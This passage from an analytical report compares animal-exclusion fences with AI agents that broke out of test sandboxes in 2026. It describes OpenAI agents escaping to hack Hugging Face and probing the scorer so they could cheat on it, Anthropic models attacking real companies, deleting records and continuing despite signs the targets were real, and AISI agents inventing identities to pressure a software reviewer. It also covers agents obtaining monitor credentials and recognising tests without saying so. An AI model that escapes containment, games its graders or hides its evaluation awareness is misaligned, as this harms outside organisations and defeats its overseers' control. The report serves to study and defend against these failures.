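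A simple correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose a barrier beaten by new behaviour is *k* times as likely to reach the literature as one that failed in an ordinary way. If the share in the literature is *s*, the true share is

s / (s + k(1 − s))

If *k* were 10, the strict count of 20% would fall to 2.4%, and the wide count of 60% to 13%. Ten is only an example, because nobody has measured *k*. But even a moderate preference for surprises would mean that new behaviour causes few of the failures.

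Unseen breaches, by contrast, make the estimate too low. The first lasso climb happened while the scientists were asleep, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and only the camera recorded it. Sara Ruane, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved in the work, thinks the behaviour would probably have gone unnoticed without the video (Montanari 2021, *Invasive snakes move their bodies like lassos*). Biologists would have found an empty nest box above an intact guard, and might have blamed a bird or a loose fitting.

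The table's answers for Area 50 and the predator-proof fences are largely inferred, because hardly anyone saw the animals get in. If the animals used new behaviour in both places, the strict count would also be three in five. That seems unlikely for the fences, where repairs have stopped incursions, but the records don't rule it out. The strict count of one is best read as a minimum for these five barriers, though one in five may be far too high a rate for barriers in general.

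Larger samples of the same kind wouldn't remove either bias. A better estimate would need a list of barriers drawn up before anyone knew how they had performed, cameras at randomly chosen points, and the same rules for deciding what counts as undocumented. If the true share is about 20%, roughly 60 failed barriers would be enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points. Long and Robley's survey of Australian fences came closest to such a list, but most of its sites had no systematic monitoring.

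## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

AI developers keep transcripts of their test runs, including those in which nothing goes wrong, whereas nobody keeps a full record of what happens along a fence. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic searched 141,006 runs for agents that had got onto the internet. It began the search because agents at its rival OpenAI had just broken into another company's systems.

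Most of the agents in these incidents were taking cybersecurity tests. In one common type, a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. For these tests, developers switch off some of the safeguards used in their public models to measure the most a model can do. The sandbox therefore has to hold an agent instructed to attack computers.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

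On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had left a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. In its later technical report, OpenAI says agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve the platform's datasets, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data in this incident.

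METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this test, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them (at most 6%, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000) found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 (at most 3.5%) joined the attack.

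These percentages don't measure how hard the sandbox was to leave, because agents that found something useful shared it with others, much as the macaques in Mauritius helped the rest of their troop across a fence. The 700 attackers were therefore closer to many agents using a few discoveries than to 700 agents each making a separate breach.

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of why the agents attacked another company. OpenAI first said that they were looking for the test's solutions. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

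METR's investigation covers the agents much better than the barrier. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) states that the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the compromise were outside its scope. The account of how the sandbox failed comes mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

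### Was the route undocumented?

Some of the agents' behaviour was already on record before the Hugging Face incident. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service. By 26 May, some had used that service to get online, and an internal team had seen signs of both the messaging and the internet access. In late June, agents took control of the service, and in early July it crashed. OpenAI then blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The events that led to the Hugging Face incident began the next day, and the agents got out through a new, separate flaw in the same service.

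Whether this counts as undocumented behaviour depends on when the sandbox was designed. As far as its report shows, OpenAI had no record of such behaviour before May, so the route was probably undocumented when the original sandbox was designed. For the version repaired in July, only the particular flaw was new. The pole guard on Guam is a clearer case of undocumented behaviour, because nobody could have warned its designers about the lasso, whereas some OpenAI staff knew that agents were misusing this service.

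Undocumented behaviour seems the nearest match for the breach, because the agents had to discover the hole before they could use it, and checking the sandbox against its plan would not have revealed it. The flaw could also be called a defect, since software with a security hole doesn't do what its makers planned, and neither does a mesh with openings that are too wide. The breach also has something in common with fish passing a barrier alongside permitted traffic, because the service was one of the few openings that the sandbox needed for ordinary work.

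Once the known routes were blocked, any further breach would probably use an unknown one. A new route was also more likely because OpenAI had trained the internal prototype during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and get online, so the prototype may have learned that looking for such openings worked. Patterson's foxes also got better at crossing their fence with experience.

### An open path at Anthropic

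Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes a different sort of failure. The review found three incidents, comprising six runs, in which a version of Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The model was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that provided the test environments, had left them connected to the internet.

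Four of the six runs attacked the same company, which had the same name as the fictional target. In July Anthropic reported that the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later analysis, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and the model then got into a security company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

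The first search had missed a set of transcripts. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs by four models, all in environments built by the same partner.

All of these are setup defects, comparable to a gate left open in a fence. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) notes that the Claude models used no previously unknown flaws and showed no sign of trying to cheat on their tests. Even a perfect design for a sealed sandbox would not have prevented these breaches, because the sandbox in use wasn't sealed.

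### Why two in 100,000 is misleading

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of 2.1 per 100,000. If incidents occurred independently, the exact 95% interval would run from 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. Counting the six runs instead of the three incidents gives a rate of 4.3 per 100,000.

The interval is far too narrow because the incidents were not independent. They shared one misconfiguration, and four of the six runs were repeats of a single exercise. It would make more sense to count set-ups than runs. One partner's set-up had an open path, out of however many Anthropic used. Another 100,000 runs on properly sealed machines would lower the rate per run without making the faulty set-up any safer.

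The right denominator is also uncertain. Anthropic picked the 141,006 runs because it believed the model could have obtained internet access in them, but the number with an open path to the internet may have been much smaller. The table shows how much the rate depends on that number. Only the first row uses a published figure, and the others are examples.

| Runs with an open path | Share in which the model broke into a real organisation |
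|---|---|
| 141,006 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 6% |

The published rate combines how often a set-up has an open path with how often runs with an open path end in a break-in. A manager deciding how much to spend on checking sandboxes would want the first figure, while someone deciding whether a model can be trusted near an open path needs the second. The combined rate can look reassuring even if a careless partner and a reckless model were both involved.

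The apparent rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. In a second search for further cases, Anthropic widened the set to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The number of known incidents rose to four, but the apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500, to less than one per 100 million transcripts.

### The UK tests with the internet switched on

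An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looks similar but involved no escape. Staff had given the agents internet access so that the tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

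In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

These actions don't count as breaches, because no barrier stood between the agents and the internet. A barrier did separate the agents from AISI's own systems, and it held. But AISI says no agent tried to break through it, so its holding doesn't show that it would stop an agent that tried.

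Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8.2% of AISI's runs, while six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs ended in a break-in. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, probably in large part because all of its runs had an open path. If 8.2% of Anthropic's runs with an open path ended in a break-in, six break-ins would imply only about 73 such runs. This is a rough illustration, not an estimate, because the tasks differed and AISI counted failed attempts while Anthropic counted successful break-ins.

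People disagreed about how surprising AISI's result was. AISI says it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the behaviour, and had never before seen agents aim social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack) at real people. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and disabled safeguards attacked real targets. Both views are reasonable, because the particular deceptions may have been new, but designers could still have foreseen that agents told to attack computers might attack real ones if they had open internet access.

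### Tasks that could not be solved

At all three organisations, some of the agents that went out of bounds could not finish their task in the intended way. Many of the OpenAI agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model could not reach its practice target and looked for another. At AISI, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by exceeding the task's intended limits.

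A broken task probably makes an agent try more often to get past its sandbox, though the sandbox itself is no weaker. Similarly, a handler in the pen gave Day and MacGibbon's animals a stronger reason to escape.

The size of this effect is unclear because nobody has published how many impossible tasks ended with the agent giving up. Without that number, the pattern could partly reflect which runs investigators examined. AISI also saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so repairing broken tasks should reduce these attempts but won't stop them all.

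### Careless builders or reckless agents?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and an alignment failure is one where the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. The models' written reasoning had described the systems they were attacking as part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely took that reasoning at face value.

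By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It identified two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed what the model could see at a point in a transcript and reran it from there. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it acknowledged more readily that it might do harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

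The research model had stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, and in July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. In most of the reruns, however, it continued the attack. The original run may have been lucky, and a single run is too small a sample to rely on, as were the two captive stoats behind the New Zealand fence.

Outside experts put more of the blame on the people who built the test environments. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, calls the incidents "preventable security mistakes" and rejects the idea of an autonomous rebellion. Ram Varadarajan, who heads another security company, Acalvio, argues that if safety depends entirely on the test environment, the environment is the weak point. Security companies have an interest in this view, but Anthropic agrees that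 the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

The two explanations are compatible. The open path explains how the models could reach real companies, and the faults in their reasoning help explain why they attacked those companies and, in some cases, continued after seeing signs that the targets were real. The barrier still failed because of a setup defect, but closing the path would fix only part of the problem, because the same model may later encounter a different gap.

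AISI's results also suggest that the choice of model matters. Mythos 5, which caused the incident that most worries Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, even though different people had built the environment. It went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The difference between the models could be smaller than it looks, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

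Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks so that it can investigate independently. As of early December, METR did not appear to have published its findings. AISI has said it also intends to have METR review its case.

### Later incidents and the full count

OpenAI had another breach after strengthening its sandboxes. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The company blamed a gap in its network restrictions, which suggests a setup error. It paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in under three months.

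The table sorts the main incidents by cause.

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Extent | Cause | Known effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | About 700 agents in the attack | Undocumented behaviour (nearest match) | Break-in at one company; access to four accounts elsewhere |
| OpenAI search task | 20 September | One agent | Defect | Messages to a public chatbot |
| Anthropic, four incidents | January, and from April | Seven runs | Defect | Break-ins at outside organisations; stolen credentials; deleted records |
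| AISI | 25–28 July | 10 of 122 runs | No breach, because internet access was deliberate | Failed attacks on real people and projects |

OpenAI's sandbox, classed by its July failure, and Anthropic's partner environments can each count as one barrier. Adding them to the five animal barriers brings the strict count of failures through undocumented behaviour to two in seven. The exact 95% interval is 4% to 71%, hardly narrower than before. The AI cases also have the same selection problem as the lasso case, because they entered the sample by making news.

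There may be more incidents than those publicly known. Kahn reports that OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more since July, that some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in some, agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the day before OpenAI disclosed that breach, it described a separate case in which a model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

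Outsiders have found other cases. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) covers further sites where independent researchers found activity by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's.

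The eventual total could be much larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that in late September OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many may prove minor or involve no breach, so adding them to the table now would be a mistake.

### How governments have responded

On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger when they introduced the bill, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill as drafted would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. Developers would have to report serious events only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in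 a structured test.

The European Union faces a similar question about its AI Act, which requires developers to reduce the risks from their models but exempts research activities. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies, and questioned whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers disagreed about the law's reach, as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reported. One argument for applying the law is that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research, even if the tests themselves are exempt.

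No formal investigation had opened by 6 December. The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, asking about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds a violation. Its powers to do so took effect on 2 August, after the breaches that both companies disclosed in July.

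## Detecting a breach nobody predicted

A surveillance wire runs along the top of the fence around Maungatautari, a forested mountain sanctuary in New Zealand. If anything rests on the wire for more than three minutes, the system texts on-call staff the location to within about a kilometre. They then have 90 minutes to respond, day or night, according to Waikato Regional Council's *Sanctuary Mountain Maungatautari*.

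This alarm works well for fallen trees, which cause nearly all the damage to the fence. But a rat that had found a new way over the hood would probably cross the wire in seconds, without triggering a text. People design both barriers and monitors around what they expect to happen, so a monitor is likely to miss the same things as the barrier.

### Ninety minutes

The wire sets off more than 110 alerts a year. Tree-fern fronds cause the most false alarms, and wētā, stick insects and birds have also triggered it. Staff check every alert. If a tree has fallen through the fence, they put up a temporary fence, then trap and monitor intensively around the spot for six weeks in case an animal got in before they arrived.

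The council says the 90-minute limit comes from a study of how long an incursion typically takes. That study is probably *Estimating the potential for reinvasion by mammalian pests through pest-exclusion fencing* (Connolly, Day and King, 2009), which modelled the chance that an animal gets in before a breach is repaired. The researchers filmed animals along the outside of the Maungatautari fence in summer and winter, at breaches simulating damage from fallen trees and floods.

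Connolly's thesis, *The Potential for Re-Invasion by Mammalian Pests at Maungatautari Ecological Island* (2008), reports that within 24 hours animals found 95% of the simulated breaches in summer and 92.5% in winter. There were 788 sightings in summer and 428 in winter. Excluding rabbits and hares, more than 95% were at night. Rodents, possums and cats were common. Stoats and their relatives were very rare, but those that found a breach almost always went in.

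The estimated chance that at least one animal would get in within 24 hours was 99% in summer and 85% in winter, according to Predator Free NZ's *What’s happening up in the hood?*. If the risk is constant through the day, the chance of an entry within 90 minutes is 25% in summer (1 − 0.01^(1.5/24)) and 11% in winter. The risk must be higher at night, and if all of it fell within nine hours of summer darkness, the chance in any 90 minutes of darkness would be 54%. A quick response therefore makes an entry much less likely than leaving a hole open for a day, but an animal will sometimes get in first.

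These figures make the danger to Maungatautari look worse than it is, because the greatest threat came from mice, which already live inside the sanctuary. The risk from ship rats is harder to judge, and Connolly thought the study probably underestimated it because rats spent more time up in the hood than at the foot of the fence.

### What the wire misses

Forty-two streams run off the mountain and pass under the fence through culverts or water gates. Staff call these crossings the weakest part of the fence. The gates have their own alarms, which signal when a gate opens. Staff also check regularly for debris holding a gate open, as may have happened at Orokonui before stoats got in.

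The alarm system runs on solar power, and its batteries charge poorly in the overcast, rainy winters. Staff spend a lot of time charging and changing them to keep the system running. Bad weather may therefore weaken the alarm just when trees are most likely to fall.

The 776 tracking tunnels and 406 traps along the inside of the fence are probably the sanctuary's best protection against an unexpected way in. A tunnel records a rat's footprints whether the rat came through a hole, over the hood or in somebody's luggage. But only three of the six rats that Innes and colleagues released walked through a tunnel.

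### The rats of Nelson

Ship rats bred inside the Brook Waimārama Sanctuary in Nelson despite a dense network of tunnels and traps. The sanctuary has 690 hectares of forest behind a 14.4 km fence. Helicopters spread poison bait there three times in 2017, and staff then checked for survivors for six months, using 2,041 tracking tunnels and several hundred traps. Under reasonable assumptions, these checks indicated a more than 95% chance that the rats were gone, according to Nathan, Schadewinkel and Mulgan (2025), in *Spatial distribution of probable ship rat reinvaders in a pest-fenced ecosanctuary*.

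Rats began to turn up in April 2018, when staff trapped a female near the public entrance. They trapped a male in July, three weeks after a falling tree had broken the fence, then found no sign of rats for eight months. They found tracks on two dates in April 2019, then nothing for more than three months. At the end of July they trapped a young rat, and over the next seven weeks they recorded 25 more sets of tracks in tunnels and trapped another 11 rats.

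The pattern of captures suggested that a single female was breeding, so in September staff spread poison by hand over 3.5 hectares around the likely nest. Eighteen days later a worker wading through a stream found the body of an adult female that had recently given birth. Genetic tests on 16 other rats from the sanctuary identified 12 as her probable offspring, from at least two litters, probably three.

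She had probably been inside since about May, judging by the estimated ages of her young. No trap had caught her, although traps about a metre from where her body lay had caught two of her young. Nobody established how she got in.

The 95% figure came from a proof-of-absence model, which estimates how likely the network would have been to detect a rat if one had been there. This estimate depends on how far rats move, because a rat that stays near its nest may not pass any tunnels. Few people have measured these distances in places with hardly any rats, so modellers have often relied on expert opinion.

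The distances varied widely among the Nelson rats. Staff caught eight of the 12 offspring within 200 m of where the mother was found, but one had travelled at least 1,510 m. Captures also seemed to cluster along streams, although the team did not test this formally. Nathan and her co-authors cite a suggestion that breeding females are fairly sedentary. If so, a model that gives every rat an average range would overestimate the chance of detecting a breeding female, the animal that can do the most damage.

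The 95% estimate may still have been right. Nathan and colleagues think the rats caught in 2018 were newcomers and that the mother arrived separately, though they cannot rule out that some had survived the poisoning. The same uncertainty applied to the snakes inside Area 50 on Guam. But even a correct estimate of absence applies only to the period of the checks, because another rat may get past the fence the next night.

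Nathan and her co-authors suggest leaving harmless bait outside fences to mark any animal that eats it. A marked rat found inside must have come from outside, but an unmarked one could have come from either side.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that an intruder is present and that each check finds it with probability *d*. If the checks are independent, the chance that all *k* of them miss it is

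(1 − d)ᵏ

If *d* is 50%, as the six rats at Maungatautari very roughly suggest, five checks would miss an intruder only 3.1% of the time. But the formula fails if one intruder can avoid every check of the same kind. If a share *a* of intruders always do so, the chance of a miss becomes

a + (1 − a)(1 − d)ᵏ

which never falls below *a*, however many checks there are. The table compares the two formulas, using 10% as an invented value for *a*.

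| Checks | Chance of a miss if all checks are independent | Chance of a miss if 10% of intruders avoid every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10.0% |

After the first few checks, repeating the same kind of check does almost nothing to detect intruders that avoid it. A different kind may help more, even if it is less sensitive. Suppose a manager replaces five of ten tunnel checks with five camera checks, each with only a 30% chance of finding an intruder. If the rats that avoid tunnels do not avoid cameras, the chance of missing an intruder falls from 10.1% to 2.2%.

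Predator Free NZ's *Waikato pest distribution, detectability studied* describes a survey that used 32 cameras, partly because cameras can detect animals that avoid traps. The cameras recorded rats in nearly every area, including places that had already had pest control. Empty traps after pest control therefore don't necessarily mean that it worked, as the researchers point out in Scimex's *Waikato pests are more persistent than we thought*.

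These formulas give the chance of missing an intruder that is there. The chance that an intruder is there after a run of clean checks also depends on how likely one was beforehand. If a manager starts at even odds, five clean checks lower that chance to 3% under the first formula but only to 11% under the second.

### Searching the test runs

Anthropic's first search for breaches missed an incident because it left out some runs. The company began on 23 July 2026 and had identified three incidents by the next day. To disclose them quickly, it relied on AI agents to search, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missing set contained the fourth incident, from January. Repeating the search on the original transcripts would never have found it, because *d* was zero for those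 transcripts.

The second, much wider search began with a scan for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small test. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Its designers also knew about those four and may have had them in mind. The wider scope matters more, because the result now depends less on guessing which runs might have been online. But any incident the first scan failed to flag never reached the second stage.

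AISI acknowledges a similar limit in a monitor it uses to detect cheating on tests. Staff estimated how often the monitor misses cheating by trying it on examples they had identified by hand. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. A check of this kind can show how well a monitor recognises tricks that staff have already noticed, but it gives much less evidence of how well the monitor recognises other tricks.

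Anthropic was able to reach two of the first three organisations that Claude broke into, and neither had detected the activity. The fastest response came from the security systems of the public software registry where Mythos 5 had published its malicious package. They removed the package after about an hour. Because they were screening software for malware, they could do this without any information that an AI agent had escaped from a test. But the removal did not lead anyone to discover the breach, which Anthropic found later in its transcripts.

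### An alert that did not stop the test

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began, a security tool at OpenAI alerted staff to suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Staff traced the activity to the improvised message board that an internal team had noticed in May. Agents were using the board to move through the network, but staff judged that the test did not need to stop.

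OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That seems right, but it is hard to say how bad the decision was without knowing how many similar alerts staff had correctly dismissed. Staff at Maungatautari have an easier judgement because they can drive to the fence and check it for holes, whereas OpenAI's staff had to predict what the agents would do next.

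Agents can also reach the monitor that is watching them. On 19 July OpenAI's agents got into part of the company's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitor, so a lack of alerts would be weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Can tests show that a monitor works?

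After the incidents, Anthropic found that its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but that some offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they judged from the model's written reasoning that it was in a simulation. Running the same monitor again would probably not help much, since it would read the same reasoning. A monitor that checked only the model's actions might have a better chance.

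Detecting such breaches may be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

Tests of agents are less informative if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in earlier AISI testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for the model's predecessor were 72% and 11%.

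Anthropic has also looked for signs of this inside its models. Reviewers studied audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, they found that treating the situation as a test had shaped one of the model's choices. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for this effect.

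The 96% figure does not by itself show that a model can tell a test from real use. We would also need to know how often it suspects a test when there isn't one. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. A model that suspects a test everywhere could behave well under observation and still do harm in real use, if it concludes the harm isn't real.

### Minutes, weeks and months

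Anthropic took months to find its breaches. The alarm at Maungatautari goes off within minutes of damage to the fence, but animals that have already got inside can also go unnoticed for months. The table shows both kinds of delay.

| Event | How people found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Object on the wire at Maungatautari | Text alert | 3 minutes, then up to 90 for staff to respond |
| Tree through the Nelson fence, 2018 | Male rat in a trap | About 3 weeks |
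| Breach of the Nelson fence, 15 May 2019 | Two female rats in traps | About 14 and 17 weeks |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, April 2026 | Search of transcripts in July | About 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January 2026 | Missing transcripts found in August | About 6 to 8 months |

The Nelson delays run from the damage to the capture of a rat, and they are accurate only if managers matched the rats to the right breaches. The rats may have entered after the damage, so the time between entry and capture could be shorter.

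AI developers should be able to do better than this. A tracking card detects only the rats that walk over it, whereas Anthropic had a transcript of every run and could have read it at any time. Each run in its incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody checking every 90 minutes would have looked at even the shortest one six times, although some of those checks would have come before the model got online. Anthropic agrees that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

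Faster detection seems possible. OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the agent that got online on 20 September, much closer to the response time at the fence. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Slow detection also weakens any law that requires developers to report incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the duty to report begins only when a company knows what has happened. A developer that discovers a January breach in August could therefore report it then and still meet the deadline.

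## Which design principles held up, and how far they apply to AI agents

Most of the principles behind the better animal barriers also apply to AI agents, and some are easier to follow in software than in physical barriers. Several cases show that building mistakes and necessary openings cause many of the problems, but some of the remedies have had only one good test.

### How agents differ from animals

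Agents work much faster than animals. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, cites Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July break-in and gives a total of about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or 2.7 a minute. Few of these were attempts to cross a barrier, but developers also run agents in huge numbers. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a fence that faces 500 attempts a year would be breached once every 20 years on average. At the same success rate, a developer that launches 20,000 agents, each making one attempt, would have an 86% chance of at least one breach in a single test.

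A macaque that learns to cross a fence can help its own troop, but an agent that finds a way round a barrier can leave written instructions that any copy of the same model can follow.

New models can make old tests obsolete. IST reports that earlier OpenAI models met the same obstacle as the agents that reached Hugging Face, but gave up. The sandbox would therefore have passed a trial with those earlier models. Ship rats probably climb much as they did when Day and MacGibbon tested them, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than four months after AISI tested Mythos 5. Newer models also aren't always better behaved. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview an average score of 2.4 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, and gave the later Mythos 5 about 4.

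Other differences help the designer. A fence has to cross streams and stand near trees, but a developer chooses every connection in a sandbox and can remove any that the task doesn't need. A computer can record everything an agent does. Developers can test the exact model they plan to use, whereas biologists can test only a sample of animals. Developers can also train an agent not to try to get out.

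The table gives the equivalent of each principle for AI agents and rates the support for it from the cases.

| Principle | Equivalent for AI agents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Exceed a physical limit instead of deterring | Remove a connection instead of forbidding its use | Good, from direct comparisons in fence trials |
| Add a second layer that fails for different reasons | Nested sandboxes, decoy data, different kinds of monitor | Fair, mostly from trials |
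| Choose designs that tolerate poor building | Connections closed by default, with a check before each run | Good for the problem, but one laboratory comparison for the remedy |
| Have few gates and model what passes through them | One narrow connection, and tests with normal traffic | Good, though researchers have studied only one site closely |
| Test motivated individuals for long enough and watch how they fail | Supervised attempts to get out, with transcripts | Fair, from two sets of trials |
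| Plan for incursions | Monitors that stop a run, and a clean-up afterwards | Good at the fences |
| Measure the final outcome | Harm to outsiders as well as breaches | Good, but mostly from nesting birds |

### Limits and deterrents

In the fence trials, steel and mesh held climbing animals that electric wires did not. But an apparent physical limit may apply to only one way of climbing. The stovepipe on Guam was too wide only for snakes that climbed using two grips.

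An instruction can deter an AI agent from an action, but removing a connection limits what the agent can do. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), argues for limits because credentials that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path. Keeping credentials out protects against both documented and undocumented behaviour because the designer doesn't have to predict the path.

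Deterrents can still be useful. Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.7 from points in the model's attack on a real company. The model acted against the company's systems in about 69% of the unmodified reruns, about 23% of those where a notice on the systems said that access was not permitted, and none of those where a firm instruction from the user prohibited access. But Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite signs that its targets were real. Researchers gave the two models different cues, so the results can't be used to rank them. The results suggest that a deterrent's reliability depends on how well the agent understands its situation.

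Wording instructions clearly takes almost no effort. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to tell an agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the agent is connected by accident, but the claim about access becomes false, and the agent may then doubt that the systems it meets are real.

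Unlike most steel barriers, software limits rarely have a margin like that of the mouse mesh. A program that blocks traffic may work perfectly until an agent finds a flaw, and then every copy of that agent may be able to get through. Leaving out a connection is therefore safer than installing it and blocking it.

### Layers that fail for different reasons

The arena trials of mesh and hood on Guam are encouraging evidence for a second layer, but nobody has yet confirmed the results in the field.

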